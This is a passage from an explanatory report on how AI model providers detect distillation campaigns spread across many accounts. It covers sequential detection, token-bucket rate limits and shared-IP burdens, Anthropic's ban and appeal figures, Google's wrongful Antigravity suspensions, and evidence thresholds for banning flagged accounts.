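Recent weeks also provide little data for setting a strict threshold. Eight weeks of 40 windows each make 320, so about three windows determine where the top 1% begins, and all three may come from the same unusual week. For the later versions of the score, Khilar used all earlier weeks instead. Khilar also recommends keeping a fixed copy of old calibration data alongside the current data, so the provider can see how far its thresholds have moved.

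### Gathering evidence over several weeks

A provider can also reduce false alarms by waiting. One suspicious week may be chance, but a campaign that continues will keep producing high scores. If weekly scores are independent, the best possible test with false-positive rate α needs on average about

expected delay = ln(1/α) / D weeks

to detect a continuing campaign. D is the relative entropy between the scores of attacked and clean weeks:

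D = sum over all scores s of P₁(s) × ln(P₁(s) / P₀(s))

Here P₁(s) is the chance of score s in a week with the campaign, and P₀(s) is its chance in a clean week. D measures how much evidence an average attacked week provides. If scores have the same distribution in both kinds of week, D is zero and waiting doesn't help.

A simplified detector might report only "alarm" or "no alarm" and raise an alarm in 2% of clean weeks. If it also raises one in 90% of attacked weeks, D is about 3.2. At α = 1%, ln(1/α) is 4.6, so the expected delay is about a week and a half. A faint campaign that triggers an alarm in only 10% of attacked weeks is still detectable in principle, but D falls to 0.084 and the expected delay grows to about 55 weeks.

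The formula assumes that the provider knows how attacked weeks score, which it usually doesn't. Khilar used a method that needs only past clean weeks. The method ranks each new week's score against the earlier ones and converts the rank into a number that is large for unusually high scores. It multiplies these numbers together week by week and raises an alarm when the product reaches 100. If new clean weeks resemble past clean ones, the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most 1%.

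This protection slows detection even when the attack is obvious. With 320 past windows, the most extreme rank is first out of 321, which multiplies the evidence by about 9.4. Two such weeks give a product of about 89, just short of the 100 needed for an alarm, so the alarm comes in the third week. With more calibration history, a single week could multiply the evidence by a larger factor.

Waiting filters out one-time events, such as a homework deadline. It doesn't protect customers who do the same unusual work every week, because the evidence against them accumulates just as it would against a distiller. To avoid flagging these customers, the provider has to calculate D against the legitimate group that most resembles the attackers. If that group behaves exactly like the attackers, D is zero and waiting longer won't distinguish the two groups. Khilar didn't measure how long the method takes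 with the direction-only score, the most reliable of the three versions.

### From a few hundred accounts to a real service

Khilar worked alone, and the results come from 24 development weeks and 17 later ones. Repeating the same test with different random draws gave detection rates of 79%, 85%, 88% and 93%, so small differences between detectors mean little. In the study's favour, Khilar published the code and recorded 184 predictions, including the 74 that failed, before the runs that tested them, though there is no outside record of when the predictions were written.

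WildChat also differs from API traffic because it contains people chatting, while API queries come largely from programs. Programs reuse templates and run on schedules, so benign coordination is probably more common on an API. However, using network addresses instead of real account names may have made Khilar's detectors look worse, since many people can share one address and together may look like a single heavy user with strange habits. It is hard to say which effect is larger.

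The biggest difference is the share of attackers, which was at least 280 times as high in Khilar's attacked windows as on a service with 50 attackers among 100,000 accounts. Khilar tried to narrow the gap by pooling accounts from different weeks into larger populations. Calibration then failed, with false-positive rates of 14 to 90% in one set of tests. With 5,000 to 7,552 accounts, the version that scores up to 20 groups still had 5% false positives under its best calibration, against a target of 1%. Precision also fell, from at least 94% in the small windows to 54–73%.

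Khilar estimates that the same version would flag about 160 legitimate accounts a week on a service with 100,000. Even if it found all 50 attackers, they would make up less than a quarter of the flagged accounts. At attacker shares of 2.5% or below, Khilar found no detector that both met its false-positive target and caught most campaigns. *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (2026) describes a similar problem for a monitor that detects cyberattacks split across accounts. The monitor still helped when there was 100 times as much background traffic as attack traffic, but it performed much better when there was ten times as much.

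In a later study, *Fingerprinting the Dispatchers behind Distributed Model Extraction*, Khilar (2026) analysed the start and end times, but not the content, of 2.2 million requests made over three hours to Chutes, a working model service. The detectors looked for accounts that seemed to share the same software. With settings fixed in advance, they falsely flagged at most 4% of random groups of accounts. However, an alarm threshold that simulated and light traffic almost never reached was too low for heavy production traffic.

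Timing has the same weakness as content. In a separate experiment, Khilar simulated a company that spread one queue of jobs over ten of its own accounts, and its traffic looked exactly like a campaign. On Chutes, the detectors also found two real groups, of 46 and 56 accounts, whose members had sent almost identical numbers of requests. The timestamps strongly suggest that each group shared one program, but they can't show whether its operator was doing anything wrong.

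## Whom do plain rate limits burden?

Rate limits mostly burden customers who send queries in bursts, people who share an internet address or a company account, and new customers without a track record. These limits do little against an attacker who spreads queries over many accounts.

### How a limiter counts

A common method is the token bucket, which Farkiani, Liu and Crowley describe in *Rethinking HTTP API Rate Limiting* (2025). A bucket fills with permits at a steady rate, up to a maximum. Each query uses one permit, and the limiter refuses any query that arrives when the bucket is empty. (Engineers call the permits tokens, but they have nothing to do with the word fragments that language models process.) If the bucket held p permits t seconds ago, and nobody has sent a query since, it now holds

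permits = min(B, p + r × t)

where r is the number of new permits per second and B is the most the bucket can hold.

Suppose a rate limiter's bucket gains one permit a second and holds at most 60. Two customers each send 14,400 queries a day, a sixth of what the limit allows. One sends a query every six seconds and always finds a permit. The other sends 600 queries in the first minute of every hour. The 60 saved permits and the 60 that arrive during that minute cover 120 queries, so the limiter refuses the other 480, or 80%, on their first attempt. With perfectly timed retries, each burst would take nine minutes instead of one.

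The burden on bursty customers therefore depends on the size of the bucket, which a limit stated "per minute" doesn't specify. A bucket of 600 permits would have let every burst through. Anthropic's *Rate limits*, a guide for API customers, warns that a limit of 60 queries a minute may be enforced as one per second, so even a short burst can fail.

To deter misuse, most limiters count refused queries towards the limit, according to Farkiani and colleagues. A program that immediately resends every refused query can therefore use up its allowance on failures.

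### Whose queries count together

A provider also has to choose whose queries share a bucket.

| Limit counted per | Whose use can exhaust it | How an attacker gets more |
|---|---|---|
| Network address | Everyone behind the address | Rents more addresses |
| Key | Every program that uses the key | Creates more keys |
| Account | Everyone who uses the account | Opens more accounts |
| Organisation | All of its teams and programs | Registers more organisations |

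Anthropic counts use by organisation, and Alibaba Cloud adds up the use of every user, workspace and key under a customer's main account. Customers therefore can't multiply their allowance by creating keys, but one team's overnight job can block the same company's customer-service chatbot. Anthropic lets an organisation cap each of its workspaces to prevent this.

Pooling a rate limit across a company helps when colleagues work at different times. For its coding agent, Claude Code, Anthropic suggests that a company with 200 users might request 20,000 tokens a minute for each, or 4 million in total. One developer can then exceed 20,000 while others are idle. But if everyone starts at once, as in a live training session, the company may need a higher limit.

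### People who share an address

Rate limits per network address can refuse people because of traffic from strangers who share their address. The older internet address system, IPv4, has only 4.3 billion addresses, so many internet providers use carrier-grade NAT, which places many subscribers behind one public address. Suppose a website allows 100 queries a minute per address, and 500 households behind one address each send a query every two minutes. Together they send 250 queries a minute, and the site refuses 60% of them. A bot with its own address could send 100 queries a minute without being refused.

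Cloudflare, a company that delivers and filters traffic for many websites, measured this problem in a study published in October 2025. Giotsas and Fayed, in *One IP address, many users*, first had to find out which addresses were shared, since nothing in a web request reveals it. They collected examples in several ways:

- They traced network routes from over 9,000 measurement probes around the world. A route through a range of addresses reserved for carrier-grade NAT is strong evidence of sharing.
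- They searched the names and registration records of addresses for terms such as "cgnat", and checked that the internet providers concerned really used it.
- They took the addresses of VPNs and proxies, which users choose themselves, from public lists and from services they subscribed to.

*An Internet-wide view of large-scale IP Sharing*, a slide deck by Giotsas, Fayed and colleagues, reports that the resulting collection had 215,770 addresses behind carrier-grade NAT, 179,448 VPN and proxy addresses and 878,560 others. Cloudflare trained a classifier on 70% of the collection and tested it on the rest, keeping neighbouring addresses in the same part. The classifier used signs such as the variety of browsers and destinations behind each address and its neighbours. It was 98% accurate in this test and 96% accurate on separate data from proxies and a mobile operator. Most errors were VPN or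 proxy addresses that the classifier mistook for carrier-grade NAT.

Cloudflare found that its customers' websites rate limited addresses shared through carrier-grade NAT three times as often as unshared ones, although their traffic was no more bot-like. Bots sent 4.8% of requests at the median shared address and 4.7% at the median unshared one. The average was 7% for shared addresses and 13.1% for unshared ones, because some unshared addresses carry only bot traffic, while bots mostly send less than 15% of requests at shared ones.

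The likely cause is volume, since the shared addresses sent 16 times as many requests. The bot rates come from Cloudflare's own bot detector, so the comparison depends on that detector's accuracy. The threefold difference is between addresses, so it doesn't show how often individual subscribers were refused, though limiting one address can affect hundreds of subscribers.

Plain rate limits mainly burden poorer regions. North American and European organisations received the largest blocks of addresses decades ago, before most people elsewhere were online. The proportion of addresses that are shared is highest in much of Africa and in Central and Southeast Asia. African addresses also appear to have the most users each.

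These data concern websites in general, not model APIs. A provider that counts queries by account avoids the problem for signed-in customers. Limits by IP address could still affect free demonstrations, sign-up pages and other services that people use without an account.

### Can a cap separate attackers from customers?

An attacker may send no more queries per account than a legitimate customer, as in two campaigns described earlier. Anthropic's September threat report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), gives enough detail to estimate average use per account in four distillation campaigns, including those two.

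| Company accused | Exchanges | Accounts | Period | Exchanges per account per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | 151 million | 3,500 | May to July | About 480 |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | 770,609 | 273 | 10 days | About 280 |
| Xiaomi | 400,000 | 1,500 | 20 days | About 13 |
| Moonshot | 300,000 | 5,380 | 10 days | About 6 |

On Alibaba's busiest day the average was about 860. The figure of 480 is rough, because Alibaba also used a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts that Anthropic banned. If both pools had been active throughout, the average would be closer to 200. Moonshot's figure is so low because the company was passing its own customers' queries to Claude.

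Coding agents easily reach these volumes because they query the model again after each step of a task. *TraceLab* (Zhu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) recorded 43 developers using Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. The agents averaged 8.8 model calls per request from a developer, so about 55 requests would produce 480 calls. The average session had 84 calls, and about one in 100 had more than 1,100, though a session can last longer than a day.

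Heavy sessions also account for much of the legitimate work. *Semantics, Workflows, and Infrastructure* (Zheng, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) analysed 11.7 million requests to a large service for general-purpose agents. The median session had two requests, but the busiest 5% of sessions produced 56% of the total. A cap that affected only those sessions could therefore disrupt more than half of all requests. Round-the-clock activity is also a poor warning sign, because automatic triggers started 36% of tasks, spread fairly evenly over the day.

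Evaluation also requires many queries. A developer who tests a chatbot with 500 conversations of four turns each sends 2,000 queries per run, more than an average account in Alibaba's campaign sent in four days. At 40 queries a minute, one run takes 50 minutes.

Providers' published limits allow for such customers. Alibaba Cloud's *Coding plan overview* describes a plan that allows 6,000 requests in five hours and 90,000 a month. The monthly limit works out to 3,000 a day, six times the average in the campaign that Anthropic attributes to Alibaba. Anthropic's lowest standard tier allows 1,000 or 4,000 queries a minute, depending on the model. Even at the lower rate, an account could send 480 queries in 29 seconds.

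Monthly spending caps may be the tighter limit. Anthropic's lowest standard tier caps spending at $500 a month. Claude Code costs companies an average of $150 to $250 per developer per month, so the cap would cover two or three developers. In the *TraceLab* data, a model call cost about $0.11 at list prices. At that price, an account sending 480 queries a day would reach the cap in under ten days, while one sending six a day would spend about $20 a month.

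What a cap does achieve is to force an attacker to use more accounts:

accounts needed = queries wanted per day / cap per account

At its peak, Alibaba's campaign sent nearly 3 million exchanges a day. With a daily cap of 480 exchanges per account, it would have needed about 6,250 accounts, and with a cap of 100, about 30,000. The three companies that Anthropic accused in February had used about 24,000 accounts between them, so a cap of 100 might slow a campaign of this size without making it impossible. The same cap would also limit a developer to little more than one average coding session a day.

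### How many users do providers expect to affect?

In July 2025, Anthropic announced weekly limits that it expected to affect fewer than 5% of subscribers. It has not published a similar forecast for its API. Its email to subscribers, reposted as *Claude Code weekly rate limits*, gave account sharing, reselling and heavy use, such as running Claude in the background all day, as reasons for the limits. Sharing and reselling accounts broke Anthropic's rules, but the same limits applied to all subscribers.

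VentureBeat reported that most subscribers to the largest plan could expect 240 to 480 hours a week with Sonnet 4 and 24 to 40 with the more powerful Opus 4. A week has 168 hours, so a Sonnet user would have to run more than one session at a time to reach the limit. An Opus user could reach the Opus limit in one or two days of continuous work.

In March 2026, Anthropic made subscribers' five-hour allowances run out faster on weekday mornings, US Pacific time, to manage demand. An employee estimated that about 7% of users would reach limits they would not have reached before, according to MacRumors' *Claude Code Users Report Rapid Rate Limit Drain, Suspect Bug* (2026). On the largest plan, the share was about 2%, according to PiunikaWeb (2026). The employee advised users to move large background jobs to quieter hours.

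An ordinary change in capacity can therefore affect a larger share of users than a detector with a 1% false-positive rate would flag, although these percentages are not themselves false-positive rates.

### Which changes reduce the burden?

Limiting requests by account instead of IP address protects people behind carrier-grade NAT, but it requires everyone to sign in, and attackers can open more accounts. When Anthropic banned the pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to another. Cloudflare's study suggests that limiting by account would help many legitimate users, but didn't measure how many refusals it would prevent.

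A provider can make new accounts less useful to attackers by starting customers on low limits and raising them as they build a record. Anthropic starts some new organisations in an Evaluation tier, below its standard limits, and raises them automatically. For its Opus 5 model, the three standard tiers allow 1,000, 5,000 and 10,000 queries a minute, with monthly spending caps of $500, $1,000 and $200,000. Low starting limits also restrict honest newcomers, who can ask for a higher limit, though some providers require an identity check first. An account with a good record may still be used in an attack, since attackers also use API keys stolen from legitimate companies.

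Providers can also stop counting text that takes little computation to process. A coding agent resends the whole conversation with each call, but the provider has usually stored most of it in a cache after the previous call. Anthropic's input limits for most models exclude text read from this cache. In the *TraceLab* data, an average call contained about 154,000 word fragments of input, and all but 6,600 were read from the cache. Under a limit of 2 million fragments a minute, an organisation could make about 13 such calls a minute if all input counted, or about 300 if cached text were excluded. Excluding cached text would help long coding sessions far more than short, unrelated questions.

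A batch queue helps customers who can wait for results. They submit many queries at once, and the provider processes them when it has capacity. On Anthropic's lowest standard tier, one batch can hold 100,000 queries and the queue can hold 200,000. The customer in the earlier example could submit each hour's 600 queries as a single batch and avoid the refusals. Coding agents can't do this, because each call depends on the result of the previous one.

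Clear error messages help customers who do reach a limit. Anthropic's API returns an error that identifies the limit the customer exceeded and usually gives the number of seconds to wait. But it returns the same error type when an organisation reaches its monthly spending cap, without a waiting time in the usual field. A program that doesn't check the more detailed error code may keep retrying without success until the next month.

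Better-timed retries have the clearest measured effect. Farkiani and colleagues replayed 800 requests from a website's search log, with 27 users sharing one bucket. The usual method, exponential backoff, waits a random time after a refusal and doubles the maximum wait after each further failure. They compared it with a program that sends faster after a success and cuts its rate after a refusal. The program reduced refusals by 70%, but the job took 21% longer. When the programs also shared information about their load, refusals fell by 93% and the job took 28% longer. The researchers assumed that the server gave no waiting times, so the tests don't show how much those would help.

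Websites that have to limit by address could set higher limits for addresses known to be shared, but this would also let an attacker behind a shared address send more requests. Cloudflare says it is using its classifier to improve its own security products and is working with customers on how they might use the results. It has not published a before-and-after comparison.

Another approach gives each person an allowance that works from any address without identifying them. Cloudflare's *Anonymous credentials* (2025) explains a basic version called Privacy Pass:

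1. The user signs in to a trusted service, which allows each person a fixed number of single-use tokens, such as 100 an hour.
2. The user's software creates a random number for each token and disguises it. An issuer signs the disguised number, and the software then removes the disguise without spoiling the signature.
3. The user sends one token with each request. The website checks the signature and that nobody has used the token before, but can't tell who received it.

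Cloudflare expects this to matter more as AI agents spread, because one platform may use identical software to send many people's requests from a few addresses. But if a user turns out to be an attacker, a website can't cancel their remaining tokens, and a large allowance needs many signatures.

Newer designs use one credential for many requests. In Cloudflare's tests, a server took 1.35 milliseconds to issue a credential for 1,000 requests, compared with 99 milliseconds for 1,000 single-use tokens of one efficient kind. But checking the credential took 0.74 milliseconds per request, compared with 0.057 for a token. Issuing the credential and checking it for all 1,000 requests would take about 0.74 seconds of server time, almost five times as long as with the tokens. Another design lets a website withdraw a user's remaining allowance, but each check takes about 1.8 milliseconds and the user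 can send only one request at a time.

These systems still need someone to ensure that each person gets only one allowance. Apple has used limited batches of tokens since 2022, and Mozilla (2026) says they showed that such rate limits work for websites. But Apple's system relies on device attestation, a check of the user's device. Mozilla objected to an earlier proposal because whoever ran such checks could decide which devices and operating systems to accept. In June 2026 Cloudflare announced that it would develop a new system with the makers of Firefox, Chrome and Edge (The Next Web, *Cloudflare teams up with Chrome, Firefox, and Edge*). The new system would add little for a paid model API, whose provider already knows which account sent each query, but it would be more useful for free services that don't require signing in.

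## What do providers' own figures and known wrongful bans show?

Anthropic overturned 42,000 account bans on appeal in the first half of 2026, so it has probably banned tens of thousands of accounts by mistake. But its published figures cover every kind of violation and don't show what share of legitimate customers it banned. The Google cases below show how some wrongful bans happen, though none is known to involve a detector of model copying or evasion.

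### Anthropic's counts

Twice a year, Anthropic publishes how many accounts it banned, how many appeals it received and how many bans it overturned. The counts below come from Anthropic's *Platform Security* (2025) and from three editions of its page *System Trust and Reporting*, dated August 2025, January 2026 and July 2026. The percentages are calculated from these rounded counts.

| Period | Bans | Appeals | Bans overturned | Appeals per ban | Overturned per appeal | Overturned per ban |
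|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 3.3% | 4.2% | 0.14% |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 5.1% | 2.9% | 0.14% |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.6% | 3.3% | 0.12% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 3.5% | 10.6% | 0.37% |

In the latest period, bans and appeals both rose about eightfold, but overturned bans rose 25-fold. If appeals had succeeded as often as in the previous period, Anthropic would have overturned about 13,000 bans instead of 42,000. Anthropic doesn't explain the change. Its detectors may have become less accurate, one faulty rule may have banned thousands of customers at once, or reviewers may have become more lenient.

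The counts may also cover more kinds of violation than before. The first two editions mention only breaches of the Usage Policy, which sets out what people may do with Claude. Since January 2026, the page has also listed breaches of the consumer and commercial terms and of the policy on supported regions. However, the big jump came one period after the wording changed, so the change alone doesn't explain it.

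### Why neither percentage is the false-positive rate

Anthropic's page doesn't give the number of legitimate accounts, which is needed to calculate a false-positive rate. Dividing overturned bans by all bans instead estimates the share of bans that were wrong.

Even for that purpose, 0.37% is probably too low. Many wrongly banned people never appeal, and reviewers sometimes uphold a wrongful ban. Let a be the share of wrongly banned customers who appeal, and r the share of their appeals that succeed. If reviewers never reinstate anyone who broke the rules, then

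wrongful bans = overturned bans / (a × r)

The table applies this formula to the latest period, with invented values for a and r.

| Wrongly banned customers who appeal (a) | Their appeals that succeed (r) | Wrongful bans | Share of all bans |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 90% | 93,000 | 0.8% |
| 20% | 70% | 300,000 | 2.6% |
| 5% | 50% | 1.7 million | 15% |

All three rows fit the published counts, although the last has 18 times as many wrongful bans as the first.

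The share of appeals that succeed, 10.6%, is no better an estimate of the share of bans that are wrongful. The two would be equal only if reviewers made no mistakes and people who don't appeal were innocent as often as those who do. Anthropic would then have wrongly banned 1.2 million accounts in six months. But innocent people are probably more likely to appeal, since a paying customer has more reason to do so than someone who opened 1,000 fake accounts and can open 1,000 more.

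Fake accounts also distort the comparison with all bans. Suppose bots had registered 10 million of the 11.4 million banned accounts. The 42,000 overturned bans would then be 3% of the remaining 1.4 million. If bots registered another 10 million accounts and Anthropic banned those too, the share of all bans that were overturned would fall by almost half, even though Anthropic treated real customers no differently.

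The counts are least useful for identifying how often a detector mistook customers for copiers. Anthropic's February disclosure covered roughly 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Even if the company banned all of them in the first half of 2026, they would make up only 0.2% of its bans in that period. A copying detector could therefore be wrong about many of the accounts it flags without changing the totals much. The page also doesn't count warnings or customers whose answers a provider deliberately made worse.

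### Which figures would give a rate?

With two more numbers, anyone could calculate the false-positive rate for bans:

false-positive rate = (bans × share of bans that were wrong) / legitimate accounts

The provider could estimate the share of wrongful bans by having a second team review a random sample, including bans that nobody appealed. If it left out obvious fake sign-ups, sampled 1,000 of the remaining 1.4 million bans, and found that 50 were wrong, the estimated share would be 5%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 3.7% to 6.5%. That would imply 70,000 wrongful bans, which is a false-positive rate of 0.14% of accounts per half-year if the service has 50 million legitimate accounts, or 1.4% if it has 5 million.

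The provider would have to sample each type of violation separately. If copying accounts for 0.2% of bans, a random sample of 1,000 from all 11.4 million would contain about two copying cases.

It would also need separate figures for free users, subscribers and API customers, since API customers are probably far fewer and send far more queries.

### Error rates in regulatory reports

The European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires online services to publish data on their content moderation at least once a year. According to the European Commission's *Harmonised transparency reports under the DSA bring enhanced clarity* (2026), the first reports in a common format were due in February 2026. The format includes measures of how accurate automated moderation is.

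Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) covers only some features of Claude.ai, its chat service, from May to December 2025. The overview gives no error rate. The figures are in a separate template, whose format Anthropic considers not always suitable for a service like Claude.ai. Any error rate there would describe the moderation of harmful or illegal content in a chat product, so readers could learn little from it about API customers whom Anthropic suspects of copying its model.

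A false positive rate could understate what users experience in two ways. A company might calculate it from successful complaints, which would miss the people who never complained. It might also give a separate rate for each classifier. Anthropic, for example, uses Claude models as classifiers and can run several at once, each looking for a different kind of harm. If ten classifiers each wrongly flagged 0.1% of conversations, and their errors never coincided, together they would wrongly flag 1%.

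Search Engine Land's *Google Ads boosts accuracy in advertiser account suspensions* covers Google's advertising business, not its machine learning APIs. It reports that incorrect suspensions of advertisers fell by over 80% after Google clarified its policies and used its Gemini models to improve detection. Without a starting rate, readers can't tell how common the errors were or still are. An 80% fall could be from 1% of advertisers to 0.2%, or from 0.01% to 0.002%. Google also says that it resolves 99% of appeals within 24 hours, but wrongly rejected appeals count as resolved too.

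Mistaken suspensions of advertisers show why an independent check would be useful. AdExchanger reported several, including one for suspicious pricing after Google's AI took numbers from the wrong parts of a merchant's website. In another case, an advertising agency took most of a day to reach a human employee, who immediately saw that the stated reason, suspicious payments, was wrong.

### The Google account disabled in November 2026

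In the best-documented recent mistake, Google disabled the account of Noah Dunnagan, a developer who was trying to use Antigravity, its app for coding with AI agents. Dunnagan posted about it on X on 28 November 2026. According to Sharma (2026), in *A Google account ban just went viral*, Google disabled the account during an identity check that the app required before giving access to its models. The detector therefore seems to have acted before Dunnagan could send those models a query from the account.

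TechSpot's *Google expands SMS verification after developer gets wrongfully banned* (2026) reports that the account was a secondary one Dunnagan had created a few years earlier. Google wrote in its notice that someone appeared to have created or used the account alongside several others to break its policies, possibly with a bot. Google would consider deleting the account from 24 October 2027 if Dunnagan didn't resolve the problem.

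Google restored the account within a day. According to *Google Admits Viral Account Ban Was a Mistake* (Faisal, 2026), Dunnagan then explained that the account had been inactive for a long time and that starting a trial on it had set off Google's fraud detection. On 30 November, Google called the suspension "a mistake on our part" and said it had nothing to do with AI usage. It attributed the error to automated systems that look for hijacked or abused accounts, and said that such false positives are rare but gave no rate.

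An account used for the first time in years to sign up for something new looks like one that a thief has taken over, but it also looks like one whose owner has just heard about a new product. If the trial was for an AI service, signing up for it helped cause the flag, though Dunnagan's use of the service could not have.

Orient_Dijital reported a similar problem on Google's developer forum, in *Antigravity cannot be used due to too many failed login attempts*. The user had bought the most expensive Antigravity plan with a new Gmail address, but the app refused to connect and Google disabled the account, citing too many login attempts. Another user replied with the same complaint. If these reports are right, a fault in the app may have caused the failed logins that Google's security system then treated as suspicious.

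The consequences can also spread beyond the service that raised the flag. While Dunnagan's post was circulating, another developer, Ed Andersen, wrote that trying to pay for fried chicken by phone had frozen his Google Payments account. The freeze stopped his advertising income and suspended his YouTube channel from the programme that pays creators. Sharma notes that a developer who loses access to Claude or Codex loses a coding tool, while one who loses a Google account can also lose email, photos and the means to reset other passwords.

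Google says that people who misuse Gemini or Antigravity normally get a warning first, and then lose access only to that service. But its security systems can also flag a customer's whole account by mistake. Google is expanding verification by text message so that more of these customers can restore their accounts without contacting support.

### The Antigravity suspensions of February 2026

Earlier in the year, Google had suspended many Antigravity users for connecting their logins to OpenClaw, an open-source agent that manages email and browses the web. The connection let them use Gemini models at the subsidised price Google intended for its own app, according to Digital Watch's *OpenClaw users face account suspensions under Google AI rules*. The extra traffic slowed the service for others. Varun Mohan, a Google DeepMind engineer quoted by VentureBeat, attributed the slowdown to "malicious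 usage".

The suspensions also affected the Gemini CLI, Google's command-line coding tool. How much else users lost is less clear. An AI-generated summary in the OECD's *Google Restricts and Suspends AI Ultra and Antigravity Users* (2026) mentions disruption to some people's wider Google accounts, but users and Google disagreed about whether the company had disabled whole accounts.

On 27 February, Google announced that it was readmitting everyone it had restricted for using third-party tools. PiunikaWeb (2026) notes that this went further than Mohan's first suggestion, which offered a way back only to "eligible" users. Google kept the rule and added the names of three banned tools, including OpenClaw, to its published guidance. It told customers who want to use such tools to pay for API access instead.

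Whether these suspensions were false positives depends on what the detector was meant to find. Most of the suspended users had apparently connected a third-party tool, so they were true positives if the detector was meant to find that violation. If it was meant to find malicious users, most of them were probably false positives, since they apparently just wanted a cheap personal assistant.

Google restored these accounts through what its forum staff called a "system-wide automated unban", without deciding who had broken the rule, so a reversed suspension was not necessarily a mistaken one. If a company counted these reversals as overturned bans, its error rate would appear to jump. Something similar could explain part of the rise in Anthropic's overturned bans, although Anthropic counts only those overturned on appeal.

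Some users said they had never used a banned tool. In *Suspended from Antigravity & Gemini Code Assist*, vrbarros described losing access after using Antigravity for a few hours. The only extra software involved was a browser extension that showed the remaining usage allowance, which Antigravity didn't show. vrbarros suspected the extension had triggered the suspension.

In *My account has been suspended, and I don't understand why*, the user had also installed a tool for checking the allowance and had logged in to four family members' accounts in Antigravity. To a detector, a tool that checks the allowance through the user's login may look like an unauthorised program, and four accounts on one computer may look like a small reseller. But neither user could see what the detector had recorded, and Google's replies didn't confirm a cause.

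In another post, *Paying customer blocked by automated False Positive (Antigravity/Gemini CLI)*, a web developer wrote that Google suspected third-party tools or resale. The developer had submitted the appeal form twice, two weeks apart, and no human had replied. Google's subscription support could not lift the suspension, and Google charged the developer for another period even though the service didn't work.

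### What such cases can't show

Case reports can prove that a kind of mistake happens, especially when the provider admits it, but they can't show how often. Anthropic's 42,000 overturned bans amount to about 230 a day, and hardly any of them became news. Most people have only the appeal form, but Dunnagan's case became news because millions of people saw the post and a Google DeepMind employee publicly promised to fix the problem.

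The reports are also one-sided. A reseller whom Google caught would have reason to post the same complaint as an innocent developer, and outsiders can't check the account's history. The provider can, but it has reasons to say little, since a detailed explanation would help attackers and might expose it to complaints. Even Google's admission in November was incomplete. Google had cited multiple accounts and a bot in its notice to Dunnagan, but in the admission it referred to hijacking and abuse in general.

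Some false positives may never be reported. If a provider secretly gives a customer worse answers, the customer may never suspect it, and a company that loses API access may not want its own customers to know. The lack of well-documented mistakes by detectors of model copying is therefore weak evidence that such mistakes are rare.

### What enforcement costs the provider

A provider loses revenue when it bans a paying customer, whether or not the ban is justified. Anthropic estimated that customers who broke its rules brought in 5% to 7% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Misuse Enforcement May Weigh on Revenue Growth* (2026). The estimate appeared in the registration statement that Anthropic filed on 26 October 2026 before a planned sale of shares, and it covers revenue recorded before the company limited or ended those customers' access.

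EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Customers It Flagged Accounted for 5% to 7% of Revenue* (2026) reports that an amended filing a week later gave total revenue for the period as $33.2 billion. The flagged customers' 5% to 7% share was therefore between about $1.7 billion and $2.3 billion. Anthropic warned that stricter enforcement could slow its growth, but it didn't predict losing all of this business.

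Copying probably explains little of that revenue. The campaigns Anthropic described in February and September involved about 169 million exchanges. At $0.11 each, the average list price of a coding agent's model call in the *TraceLab* data, they would have cost about $19 million, or roughly 1% of the lower estimate. Distillation prompts may cost more or less than coding calls, and Anthropic may know of campaigns it hasn't described. Even at ten times that cost, most of the revenue would have come from other violations.

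The estimate also depends on Anthropic's own detection, so it includes payments from any customers Anthropic wrongly identified as rule-breakers and leaves out payments from violators Anthropic hasn't found. If 1% of the money came from wrongly identified customers, they would have paid Anthropic $17 million to $23 million in nine months. Neither EconoTimes article mentions a statement in the filings about mistaken enforcement.

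These sums give a provider reason to be careful with large customers, but also to be slow to ban real violators who pay well. Small customers get less protection. Ten minutes of human review for each of the 11.4 million bans would take 1.9 million hours, and a free account brings in no subscription revenue to pay for it. A publicized wrongful ban can also drive away people whom the provider never flagged. After Dunnagan's post, several well-known developers said they would avoid Google's models or keep them away from their main accounts.

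Anthropic expanded its systems for finding and restricting rule-breakers in August and September, so its ban figures for July to December 2026 will be the first to include the stricter enforcement. If it again overturns more than a tenth of appealed bans, a one-time error in early 2026 would be a less likely explanation for the jump.

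## What should a provider do when an account is flagged?

A provider should match its response to the strength of the evidence. It can slow or check many accounts on weak evidence, but should ban an account only when the evidence is very strong. The harm from false positives depends on the response as well as on their rate. The service described earlier has 100,000 accounts and 50 attackers, and its detector catches 45 of the attackers and wrongly flags 1,000 legitimate accounts. If the provider delays answers to the flagged accounts by two seconds, most of the 1,000 legitimate customers will hardly notice, but if it bans them, some will lose a product their business depends on.

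### How strong must the evidence be?

Let p be the probability that a flagged account is attacking. If the provider acts, it harms a legitimate customer with probability 1 − p. If it does nothing, it lets an attack through with probability p. It should therefore act when

p × (cost of a missed attack) > (1 − p) × (cost of a false positive)

The probability p depends on how common attackers are and on the evidence ratio, which is the chance of seeing this evidence from an attacking account divided by the chance of seeing it from a legitimate one. If π is the share of accounts that are attacking, Bayes' rule gives

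p / (1 − p) = evidence ratio × π / (1 − π)

Putting the two together, the provider should act when

evidence ratio > ((1 − π) / π) × (cost of a false positive / cost of a missed attack)

On the example service π is 0.05%, so (1 − π)/π is 1,999. The table applies the rule to four responses, with invented costs.

| Response | Cost of a false positive, as a share of a missed attack | Evidence ratio needed |
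|---|---|---|
| Ban | 1/10 | 200 |
| Suspension until somebody reviews the account | 1/100 | 20 |
| Request for an explanation | 1/1,000 | 2 |
| Short delay | 1/10,000 | 0.2 |

An evidence ratio of 1 means the evidence is equally likely to come from an attacker or a legitimate user. At these costs, a delay is worthwhile even for accounts with no evidence against them, so the provider could slow every account. A ban needs a ratio of at least 200. A flag from the example detector has a ratio of 90, which would justify a suspension pending review but not a ban.

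Even with an evidence ratio of 200, the provider would ban about 450 innocent customers to remove 45 attackers. This is the result for a detector with a 90% detection rate and a 0.45% false-positive rate. A ratio of 200 is enough only if ten wrongful bans are assumed to be no worse than one missed attack. A provider that wants nine out of ten bans to be correct has to treat a wrongful ban as nine times as bad as a missed attack, and needs a ratio of about 18,000.

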